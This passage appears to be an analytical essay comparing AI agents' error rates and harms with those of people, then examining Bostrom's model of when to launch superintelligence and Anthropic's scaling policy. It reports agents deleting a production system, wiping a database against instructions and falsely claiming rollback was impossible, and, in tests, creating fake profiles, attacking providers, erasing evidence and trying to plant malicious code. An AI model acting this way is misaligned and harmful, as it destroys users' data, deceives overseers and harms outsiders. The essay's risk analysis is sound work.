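Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, gave a cautious version of this argument in May 2025. He said the comparison depended on how one measured it, but he suspected that "AI models probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways". To hallucinate here means to state something false with confidence. Business Today (2025), which takes the remark from TechCrunch, adds that he cited studies in which Anthropic's Claude models answered verifiable questions more accurately than human participants.

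Amodei was comparing false statements, not actions. The second half of his remark matters more for agents, because a company's checks tend to catch the mistakes it expects. In Kommersant's *ИИ-агенты провалили задания* ("AI agents failed their tasks"), the Russian entrepreneur Alexei Egorov says that agents combining two 20% discounts could arrive at a discount of 80%. A shop assistant might take off 40% instead of the correct 36%, but would be unlikely to sell the goods at a fifth of their price. Egorov says companies can lose money this way if no ordinary program checks for a minimum price.

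Tom Eggemeier, chief executive of the customer service software company Zendesk, went further than Amodei. According to *Zendesk’s CEO Says AI Is Already More Reliable Than Humans* (2025), he told CNBC that "humans are making more mistakes than AI is making hallucinations". This compares all human mistakes with only one kind of AI mistake. An agent that refunds the wrong customer has made a mistake even if every sentence it wrote was true. Zendesk also sells the technology, though Eggemeier doesn't propose using it for every request. Sergei Ryzhikov, a co-founder of the business service Bitrix24, says in Kommersant that people often err too, but he still wants them to set the task and check the result.

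### Fewer errors and more harm

None of these speakers compares how much damage the errors do. Suppose that a minor error costs 1 unit of harm and a severe one costs 100, and that people and an agent have these records:

| Per 1,000 tasks | Minor errors | Severe errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 0.1 | 60 |
| Agent | 20 | 1 | 120 |

The agent makes 58% fewer errors than staff but does twice as much harm, so its risk balance is negative. Its supporters could still truthfully say that it makes fewer errors.

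As with minor and fatal crashes, the result depends on how much weight severe errors get. If a severe error counted as 10 units of harm instead of 100, people would cause 51 units and the agent 30, so the agent would be the safer choice. The two are equal when a severe error is about 33 times as harmful as a minor one. At a weight of 100, the agent would do less harm overall than people only if it made fewer than 0.4 severe errors per 1,000 tasks, which is four times the human rate.

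A company that tried out this agent could easily miss the problem. In a trial of 1,000 tasks, minor errors would drop from about 50 to about 20, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But the trial would have a 37% chance of including no severe errors. To show with 95% confidence that the agent makes fewer than 0.4 severe errors per 1,000 tasks, the company would need about 7,500 tasks without a severe error. Even an agent that made severe errors as rarely as people do would pass that test only about half the time.

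*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes two severe errors by coding agents. In December 2025, Amazon's agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in a tool that shows cloud customers their costs. It deleted the tool's production environment, the live system that customers use, to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Also in 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped a database with records of over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although its user, Jason Lemkin, had told it not to touch live data. The agent then said that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the records.

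Engineers also destroy live systems by mistake, and two cases can't show how often agents do so without the number of tasks that such agents finished safely. The cases do show that an error count is a poor guide to risk, because it gives the same weight to a programmer who fails to fix a small defect and an agent that deletes the system containing it.

Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to "user error" because the engineer's permissions were broader than they should have been. If companies record agents' mistakes this way, the mistakes will count as human ones in any later comparison, making agents look safer and humans look worse. As with Waymo's crashes, it is better to count every incident that involved an agent, whoever set the permissions.

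### How reliable people are

The example assumes that people seldom make severe errors. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, supports this with rough estimates. US drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, about one decision in 10 billion leads to a fatal crash. Airlines flew about 40 million flights a year before the pandemic, with a handful of fatal crashes. If each flight gives the pilot 100 chances to cause a crash, the failure rate is about one in a billion.

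The post contrasts these figures with a text-generation model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which had a reliability of about 99.997%, or one failure in 33,000. Its explanation is that AI benchmarks measure average performance, while many jobs require a machine to match people's worst-case performance. A model that reads 99.9% of handwritten digits correctly has nearly solved that task, but a driver who made the right decision 99.9% of the time would soon die.

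Several readers objected in comments that drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile and can correct most bad decisions with the next one. This is a good objection to the figure of one in 10 billion. But even if a driver faced only one critical decision every 100 miles, the failure rate would be one in a million, still about 30 times lower than that text model's. The comparison remains loose, because a faulty sentence is a much smaller failure than a fatal crash.

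The post's main example, self-driving cars stuck in testing, is also out of date. Waymo now has far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so a machine can match people's worst-case performance on at least some roads. But that took a long time, since Google's project had already run for thirteen years when the post appeared. Driving is also a single task, whereas a general agent may have to handle hundreds, and a good record on one task is little evidence of how bad its worst errors on another will be.

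Other readers gave much of the credit to the people who designed the surroundings. Engineers have spent a century changing roads and cars so that drivers' mistakes do less harm, and surgery was far deadlier before surgeons improved their tools and procedures. One reader pointed out that everyday jobs have developed around the mistakes people tend to make, so putting an AI into an unchanged job is bound to cause problems.

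The safeguards on a person's work do not automatically cover an agent that takes over the job. According to Medsker and Virmani, Amazon required two people to approve certain changes, but it had written the rule for human engineers and never extended it to an agent's actions. To be fair, a company should therefore compare people working with all their usual safeguards to the agent working with only the safeguards that apply to it.

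### What the figures from software show

An agent can have a lower error rate than staff and still make more errors in total, because it can do more work. An agent with a 1% error rate that handled 10,000 tasks a day would make 100 errors, while staff with a 3% error rate who handled 2,000 tasks would make 60. In PYMNTS's *Billtrust CTO Says a 1% AI Error Rate Can Create 100 Problems* (2026), John Landy, the technology chief of the payments company Billtrust, calls for clean data and human oversight of agents.

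Software development is a good place to look for this effect because companies record every change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The study counted 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before someone merges them. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

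The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this increase may have causes other than AI. The main estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase, based on comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change, a rough sign of faults, stayed flat or fell slightly.

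A flat fault rate is reassuring about code quality, but the number of faults still rises with the number of changes. If each change is as likely to be faulty as before, a developer who makes 2.09 times as many changes would produce 2.09 times as many faults. Across the company, where the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, faults would roughly triple.

The researchers' own estimate of the increase is lower. They estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, a developer's reversals grew to 1.4 times their earlier number, while all pull requests grew to 1.8 times theirs. A team that had made 1,000 changes and reversed 20 would now make 1,800 and reverse 28. Its reversal rate would fall from 2% to about 1.6%, but it would have 40% more reversals. Many of the extra changes add new features, but in a risk balance they count as induced use, like extra trips in a robotaxi.

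Reversals are also a weak measure of harm, because somebody has to notice the fault first. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from one fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers also made 2.6 times as many bug fixes, but He and colleagues can't tell whether these repaired old defects or new ones from AI-written code. They conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and they warn that their measures miss incidents. A reversal counts the same whether the change put a button in the wrong place or stopped customers from paying, so the study can't show whether severe errors became more common.

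Open-source projects, where anyone may propose a change, provide another comparison between agents and people. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, mention earlier reports that projects accept fewer pull requests from agents than from people. This does not necessarily mean that agents make more errors. In their own analysis of 40,214 pull requests, the submitter's characteristics were the strongest predictor of acceptance for both agents and people. Acceptance may also involve very little checking, since *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made jointly by a person and an AI were closed without an explicit review. Merge rates therefore measure how projects treat contributions, and are a poor substitute for counting the faults that reach users.

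To test the severity example, researchers would have to count outages, data losses and security breaches in work done with and without agents, and estimate the cost of each. They would also have to compare similar tasks. If a company gives agents only its easiest work, a low rate of severe errors may be due more to the tasks than to the agents.

### Harms that ordinary staff do not cause

In 2026, agents built on models from leading AI companies acted against outside organisations during tests. *'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports findings by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers, then wiped the evidence. The institute also found that an OpenAI model had taken unsanctioned actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into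 an open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. The institute said it had never seen such risks so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting".

An office worker who can't finish a task does not normally attack another company to get it done. The human baseline for this kind of harm is close to zero, so a percentage margin, such as 10% safer than people, makes no sense. The harm can still be added to the balance. If such an incident has weight *w* and happens at a rate of *s* per task, it adds *wsE* to the net harm over *E* tasks, with almost nothing to subtract for harm that people would have caused. The agent has to make up for this by preventing other harm.

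Filling in *s* requires the number of tasks that ended without an incident, which a list of incidents doesn't include. Tests may also poorly predict ordinary use if the agents had wider permissions or harder tasks than a company would give them. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist whom Ahmed quotes, said of a case involving Anthropic that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". If so, the fair comparison is with an employee given the same instructions. Many employees would have asked whether their manager really meant them, and a company loses that safeguard when an agent takes over the work.

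Defenders of agents can reply that people commit fraud and sabotage. A similar dispute arose in the comments on the post *Humans are very reliable agents*, where one reader argued that passengers die either way, whether a pilot deliberately flies into a mountain or ice on the wings brings the aircraft down. The author replied that deliberate killing is closer to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues the wrong goals, than to error, and added that Wikipedia lists eight suicides by pilots on commercial flights in fifty years, out of about a billion flights, or one in 125 million.

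Deliberate and accidental harm should count equally, because a customer loses the same savings whether a clerk steals them or types the wrong number. The human baseline should therefore include deliberate harm by staff, and the agent's total should include any harm it causes by acting outside its instructions.

The baseline should include only fraud that could be committed by the people an agent replaces. If an agent replaces a bookkeeper, the bookkeeper can no longer embezzle money, but strangers can still break into the company's accounts. The agent may even increase the risk of a break-in if outsiders can trick it more easily than they could trick the bookkeeper.

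A proper comparison requires knowing how often employees with a certain level of access deliberately cause harm, how many tasks they perform, and how much everyone affected loses. It also requires the same figures for agents with the same access, including attempts that someone stopped in time. Suppose that one employee in 10,000 commits serious sabotage in a given year and that each employee performs 2,000 tasks a year, which makes one case in 20 million tasks. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent does no worse would take about 60 million tasks without an incident. At 10,000 tasks a day, a single company would need more than 16 years to complete that many, but a thousand such companies that pooled their records would need six days.

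Pooling assumes that the companies use the same version of the agent for similar work and that incidents are independent. They are not independent if one fault affects every copy. Pooling also requires reliable records. Human fraud can stay hidden for years, so the human figure is probably too low. An agent's actions are easier to record, but its own account of them may be false, as it was in the Replit case. Medsker and Virmani therefore call for logs that the system creates automatically as the agent acts and that nobody can alter afterwards.

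### Fixed budgets for severe harm

One response to this uncertainty is to stop adding severe and minor harms together. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes a method for choosing between AI systems called risk-adjusted deployment efficiency. The method first separates failures that have a defensible price, such as a mistaken refund or wasted staff time, from failures that can be ranked by severity but not sensibly priced, such as a serious clinical error or a leak of sensitive personal data.

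Only the first class enters the calculation. For each request,

net value = *U* − *λ*(*C* + Σₖ *p*ₖ*L*ₖ)

where *U* is the value of correctly completed work, *C* is the cost of running the model, retrying and human review, *p*ₖ is the probability of a failure of type *k*, and *L*ₖ is the damage it does to everyone affected. The factor *λ* converts costs into the same units as the benefits. Each type of severe failure instead has a budget *ε*, a maximum probability per request. A system that exceeds any of these budgets is out, however high its net value. In the paper's words, a severe harm is "a budget to respect, not a cost to trade".

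This is stricter than a positive risk balance. If a severe error in the earlier example counts as 20 units of harm instead of 100, people cause 52 units per 1,000 tasks and the agent causes 40, so the agent has a positive risk balance. But if the budget for severe errors is the human rate of 0.1 per 1,000 tasks, the agent exceeds it tenfold, and RADE rules the agent out however many typing errors it prevents.

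The rule encourages a company to limit what an agent can do. Abbas and colleagues suggest that a customer service assistant might draft the explanation of a refund but need a separate check before issuing the money. If such checks cut the agent's severe errors from 1 to 0.1 per 1,000 tasks, the agent would meet the budget. Even with each severe error weighted at 100, its total harm would fall from 120 to 30, half the human figure. But a human check works only if the person has time to look, and in the study by He and colleagues, human review declined as the volume of work grew.

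An ordinary program can do some of this checking instead. In Computer Weekly's *Pegasystems CEO and founder Alan Trefler on AI agent ‘madness’*, Trefler calls the plan to run thousands of unpredictable agents in one business "madness". His company sells software that runs business processes by fixed rules, so he has an interest in making this argument. But an analyst in the same article says his competitors also combine agents with rules.

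Abbas and colleagues want regulators, independent reviewers or the people at risk to help set the budgets, because the company deploying the system would like them to be loose. The budgets should hold for each affected group separately, because a system can meet them on average while failing one group much more often. Harm to people who never accepted the risk should be subject to a budget by default. The proposal is conceptual and has not been tested on a real deployment.

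A budget can also be too strict. If people make 0.1 severe errors per 1,000 tasks and the budget is 0.05, the budget rules out an agent that makes 0.07, even though it is safer than the staff who keep the job. Setting every budget at the human rate avoids this, and requires the agent to do no worse than people on each type of severe harm. For harms that staff almost never cause, the budget would be practically zero, and no feasible amount of testing could confirm that an agent met it.

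In another respect, the budgets may be too loose, because they limit the probability of failure per request and agents can handle far more requests than staff. If staff handle 1,000 requests a day and make one severe error per 10,000 requests, they make one every ten days. An agent with the same error rate that handles 10,000 requests a day makes one every day and is still within its budget. To prevent this, a regulator would also have to limit the expected number of severe failures per year, and tighten the limit per request as the agent takes on more work.

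## The argument for faster development of general AI

Regulators can judge a robotaxi or a prescription service by its record. Some people apply the same reasoning to AI as a whole, including systems nobody has built yet. They argue that people die every day of causes that a sufficiently capable AI might remove, so anyone who slows its development is causing deaths.

In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). According to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*, the causes of death he thinks AI could fix include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire.

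These causes call for very different systems. Waymo's software drives cars, and the software in the Swedish screening trial reads mammograms. Neither can do everything a person can, so a slowdown that applied only to the most general models would not affect either. Fortune asks whether anyone seriously wants to slow down AI in science and medicine, and points out that AI could also end lives.

Calling delay murder also goes beyond premise 4, which only gives deaths from delay equal weight. Murder is deliberate, whereas people who want to slow AI down are usually trying to prevent deaths. Whether they would succeed depends on how many people general AI would save and how many it would kill, and Andreessen mentions only the people it would save when he calls delay murder.

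### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to weigh the potential benefits of advanced AI against its risks. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher known for his warnings about existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The paper covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence, which would far surpass human abilities. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing, but might also kill everyone.

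Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation but will die soon without it. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence is not a safe baseline.

He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway. In practice he counts the people alive today. On this view, human extinction would be terrible because it would kill about eight billion people, but the generations who would never be born are not counted.

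The first model needs two numbers. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded. If superintelligence succeeds, Bostrom assumes that everyone will have the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Let *P* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

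(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40

or *P* < 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97%.

If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. A smaller medical benefit therefore greatly reduces the acceptable risk, though even 33% is far above any risk a regulator would accept from a car or a drug.

The general formula uses yearly death rates. At a constant rate *m*, the average remaining life is 1/*m* years. Let *m*₀ be the rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching is worth *q*₁/*m*₁ if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, while never launching is worth *q*₀/*m*₀. So launching is better if

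*P* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

With a gain of only 20 years, doubling the quality of life raises the threshold from 33% to 67%. With 1,400 years, doubling it raises the threshold only from 97% to almost 99%, because the threshold was already so high.

These thresholds are break-even points. At a risk of 96%, launching gives an average of 56 more years of life instead of 40, but that average comes from a 4% chance of 1,400 years and a 96% chance of immediate death. Someone can accept the calculation and still refuse the gamble because they don't want to maximise an average.

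### How long to wait

Besides launching now or never, developers can wait while safety research reduces the risk, just as a patient can postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom uses his second model to examine how long waiting is worthwhile.

Consider one more year of waiting. Everyone gets another year of ordinary life, and the survivors face a lower risk at launch. But a share *m*₀ of people die during the year and lose their chance, 1 − *P*, of living another 1/*m*₁ years. Measured in years of life, waiting pays if

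1 + (yearly fall in *P*)/*m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *P*)/*m*₁

Multiplying by *m*₁ and rearranging gives a simpler rule. Waiting pays as long as

yearly fall in *P* > *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁

Bostrom reaches the same result in an appendix by writing out life expectancy as a function of the launch date *t* and finding its maximum. He assumes that the risk starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a steady proportional rate *r*, so that *P* = *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*) and the yearly fall is *rP*. Putting *rP* into the rule and solving for *P* shows that launch is best once the risk has dropped to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). The best date is then

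*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

which is his formula. If it gives a negative number, he recommends launching immediately.

Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone, and researchers remove 5% of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, or 0.07%. At first the risk falls by about 2.6 percentage points a year, while the right-hand side of the rule is 1.2 points, so waiting is better. The two sides are equal after 8.8 years, when the risk is 32%.

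Life expectancy with that launch date is about 774 years, compared with 700 for launching at once. If developers waited 45 years, the risk would fall to 5%, but life expectancy would be only about 460 years, because in the model two thirds of the people alive today would die before the launch. The best choice in the model is therefore to launch at a risk of almost one in three, even though waiting longer would make the launch much safer.

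With the same 50% starting risk, the formula gives these results for other rates of safety progress:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The optimal wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, as Bostrom also points out. If progress is very slow, people die while waiting and get little in return, and if it is very fast, the launch soon becomes safe. With progress of 1% a year, launching today is optimal in the model even if humanity has only a 50% chance of surviving.

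### Checking the death rate

Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5% a year overstates the harm of waiting. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of a population of roughly 8.2 billion. His rate is three times as high because he needs a constant rate that gives people an average of 40 more years to live. Real death rates are low for most of life and high near the end, so people can have 40 years left on average while very few of them die in the next ten.

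This matters a great deal for short delays, but not for the choice between launching now and never, which depends only on the averages of 40 and 1,400 years. Over ten years, 22% of people die in the model, compared with about 8% at the present death rate, or somewhat more as today's population ages.

The rule for waiting another year applies whatever the death rate is at the time. In the example with a 50% risk and 5% yearly progress, a death rate of 0.8% would make it best to wait 27 years, until the risk was 12%. If the death rate among people alive today had risen to 1.5% by launch, the best wait would be about 16 years and the risk at launch 22%. A more realistic death rate therefore roughly doubles or triples the wait of nine years, even if one accepts the rest of the model.

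### Discounting and caution

A 1,400-year life dominates the calculation only if people value distant years as much as the next few. Bostrom therefore tests what happens if they value each later year a little less. At his medium discount rate of 3% a year, the best wait in the example grows from 8.8 to 15.3 years, and the risk at launch falls to 23%.

Discounting has a much larger effect on the first model. At a 3% discount rate, a life of 1,400 years counts for about 33 undiscounted years, and a life of 40 years counts for about 18. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching drops from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on people giving full weight to years many centuries away.

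A better life after the launch, by contrast, favors launching sooner. If it is twice as good as life today, the best wait at the 3% rate falls from 15.3 to 5.7 years. But even if life after the launch were infinitely good, immediate launch would be best in this example only if the risk were below 52%, because at higher risks waiting does more to raise the chance of reaching that life than to lower it.

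Bostrom also allows for people who dislike gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, although it leaves their average remaining years unchanged. He assumes that extra years gradually lose value, at a rate typical of estimates in health economics. This makes most of his recommended waits longer, but it lowers the simple threshold only from 97% to 93%, because a possible gain of 1,400 years outweighs moderate caution.

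### Old, sick and poor people

The best launch date differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for a safer launch, while an 85-year-old probably can't. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose and may have more to gain. Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worse off should therefore favour an earlier date. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger on average.

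Who counts as worse off depends on how we think about age. If people with few years left are badly off, the old should get extra weight, and the launch should come sooner. If a life is essentially complete at about 70, the young have a stronger claim, since they could lose years that the old have already had. Bostrom accepts that this second view would make the optimal delay significantly longer.

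He rejects the idea because people who dislike the thought of extra years at 90 may be objecting to illness and loneliness, which successful superintelligence could remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but weaker evidence about priority, because an 85-year-old may want more years and still think that a child should get them first.

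### A pause before full deployment

The models so far treat safety research as equally productive at all times. Bostrom thinks it will speed up sharply once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help with their work. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and very little progress after that. The best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

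Suppose AGI is ready, launching it now carries a 20% risk, and one year of further work would halve that risk. With Bostrom's death rates, life expectancy is 1,120 years if AGI is launched immediately and about 1,230 if it is launched after a year. If a second year of work would remove only 5% of the remaining risk, waiting that extra year would reduce life expectancy by more than 20 years, so a one-year pause is better than either launching immediately or waiting two years.

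Developers could use test results to decide how long to pause. Bostrom models a developer who doesn't know the initial risk, which could be anywhere from 1% to 99%, and who tests the system each time researchers have reduced the risk by another 20%. A system with a 20% risk passes a test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time, so the tests mostly identify very dangerous systems. They still improve the outcome, because the developer can launch early after several passes and wait after failures. Bostrom adds that this works only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

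He sees many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, move research to less careful countries or to the military, or turn into a permanent ban. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, progress could be dangerously abrupt when the pause ended. He finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses some of its head start to work on safety. Such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he notes that the present lead is only a few months.

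Bostrom also writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The surgery comparison and the nautical slogan are easier to remember than this qualification, and that difference has been a major source of complaints about the paper.

### Objections to the person-affecting calculation

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who says Bostrom strongly influenced his views on AI, finds the argument reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of leaving himself deniability, since Bostrom can present a case for rushing ahead and, if challenged, say he was only working out what one moral view implies.

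In reply to similar criticism from readers online, Bostrom wrote that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct on its own, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to examine the parts separately. In earlier papers he examined the view that gives future generations full weight in the same way. This is a fair defence of writing the paper, but it doesn't justify the unconditional statement that superintelligence is like surgery and not like Russian roulette, which holds only under the model's assumptions.

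Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but largely ignores what they want. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He adds that Bostrom says nothing about asking for humanity's consent.

Bostrom expects the effects of people's concern for others to roughly cancel out. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may prefer an earlier one for hers. This reasoning works for concern about living relatives but not for the wish that humanity should continue, because hardly anyone has an opposite wish to balance it.

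In the online discussion, Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on protecting distant generations. His critics answered that caring less about the future is very different from not caring about extinction. Even modest concern for later generations changes the result. One reader considered a case where people give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of those generations. In the example with a 50% risk and 5% yearly progress, this extends the wait from about 9 to 22 years and cuts the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

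Another objection is to how the simple model adds up harm across people. In that model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Bostrom notes that *P* could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Most people would find a plan to kill 97% of humanity monstrous, and the critic who raised this objection thinks the gamble is even worse, because it may leave nobody to rebuild.

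Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises and was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing people in a lottery and allowing technology to progress, and that people who care about equality may object to a result in which some die and others live for centuries. These replies are reasonable, but the first two make the paper less useful to anyone who argues, as Andreessen does, that delay kills. That argument works only if a higher life expectancy settles what we should do and deaths from delay are morally like killings.

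### Benefits that nobody has shown

No AI has yet slowed human ageing, so the 1,400 years are an assumption. Let *c* be the chance that a superintelligence that doesn't kill everyone also delivers this benefit, and suppose that people otherwise still have 40 years left. The condition for launching is then

(1 − *P*) × [1,400*c* + 40(1 − *c*)] > 40

If *c* is 10%, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below 77%. The threshold falls to 25% if *c* is 1%, and to about 3% if *c* is one in a thousand. The argument can therefore hold even with a lot of doubt about the medicine, but someone who thinks radical life extension very unlikely has much less reason to accept a large risk.

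A slow rollout matters less. If the treatments took 20 years to reach people after launch, the original threshold would drop only from 97% to about 95%. Limited access affects fairness more than average life expectancy. If a third of people received the treatments, launching would still raise the average at risks of up to 92%, but the other two thirds would face that risk without gaining any extra years.

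The baseline may also be too pessimistic, since people might find ways to slow ageing without superintelligence. If there is a 50% chance that other research would give people alive today the same 1,400 years, the baseline rises from 40 to 720 years, and the acceptable risk falls from 97% to 49%. This point also concerns premise 5, because an early launch that goes wrong would destroy the chance of gaining those years through other research.

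Bostrom accepts that an anti-ageing breakthrough could justify a much longer wait, and he models a sharp fall in the death rate before launch. Several readers complained that he never estimates how likely such a fall is. He replied that better longevity medicine would be welcome, that progress has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. The possibility of help from limited systems weakens the argument for rushing to superintelligence, since they might provide some of the medicine at a much lower risk. It also fits his preference for pausing late, when AI is already good at medical research.

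Finally, the calculation treats immediate death as the worst outcome. Some readers pointed out that a badly controlled AI, or a few people with complete control of one, could leave everyone else in conditions worse than death. Such an outcome would have a negative value, which the simple formula doesn't allow for. If those conditions lasted for centuries, even a small chance of them could lower the acceptable risk considerably.

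### Counting future generations

Bostrom's own earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) contains a powerful argument for waiting, though it begins with what looks like an argument for speed. He calculated that if humanity could eventually settle the surrounding supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay would mean losing the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible might therefore conclude that technology should advance as fast as it can.

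But a delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the value of the future is spread evenly over one billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, the same as the expected loss from one percentage point of extinction risk. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

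How long a delay is justified to reduce extinction risk depends heavily on whether we count only people alive today or future generations too. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 82 million expected deaths among people alive today, as many as now occur in 16 months. If AI would end all ordinary deaths, and we simply counted deaths among people alive today, a one-point reduction in risk would justify a delay of 16 months. If future generations count fully, the same reduction would justify a delay of ten million years.

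The 2026 paper is only a partial reversal, since Bostrom had already written in 2003 that the person-affecting view gives more weight to speed. People who hold that view would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive. The 2026 paper works out how to balance these risks in detail and leaves a new analysis that includes future generations to later work.

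Waiting is risky even when future generations are included, because some other disaster could destroy humanity first. Bostrom mentions a model by Binder (2021) that weighs this background risk against the risk from the launch. Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year, and the launch risk again starts at 50% and falls by 5% each year. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is then highest if the launch happens after about 64 years, when the launch risk has fallen to 2%. When only present people's life expectancy counted, the same safety progress led to a launch after 9 years, at a risk of 32%. The moral view about who counts affects the launch date here far more than most of the technical assumptions do.

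Some utilitarians argue that an AI catastrophe, unlike an asteroid impact, might not destroy all future value, because AI systems that replaced humanity might have valuable lives of their own. That would weaken the argument for waiting, but it requires confidence that these systems would have experiences worth having, and it would not help the people they replaced.

### Growth and the risk of extinction

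In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how long society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, and society can tolerate much more risk if the AI also reduces mortality.

A simplified, one-off version of the choice shows why. People who value a year of life at six times their annual consumption are offered an AI that would make them 50 times richer. They should accept an extinction risk of up to 39% if every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, but only up to 14% if the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of consumption. In the second case, even infinite wealth would add very little more, because people who are already comfortable have few urgent uses for more money.

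Extra years of life don't run into this limit as quickly. If the AI also doubles the time people have left to live, the acceptable risk in the cautious case rises from 14% to 57%. The economic argument for accepting great danger therefore depends mostly on the prospect of longer lives. Without it, moderately cautious people in a rich society have good reason to give up a lot of growth for safety.

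### When the baseline is another developer

AI companies often use a different baseline for their own decisions. They compare their systems with what competitors would build if they themselves stopped, and this comparison can favour going ahead even if everyone agrees that no AI at all would be safer.

This reasoning now appears in corporate safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates measures that Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. The previous version had committed the company to keeping the risks from its models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It acknowledges that this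 situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic promises to follow its own recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the same reasoning about competitors.

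*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post whose author takes significant responsibility for the change, says earlier versions always allowed for revisions if competitors didn't make similar commitments. But the author also acknowledges that Anthropic had given the impression that it had committed to pausing alone under some conditions.

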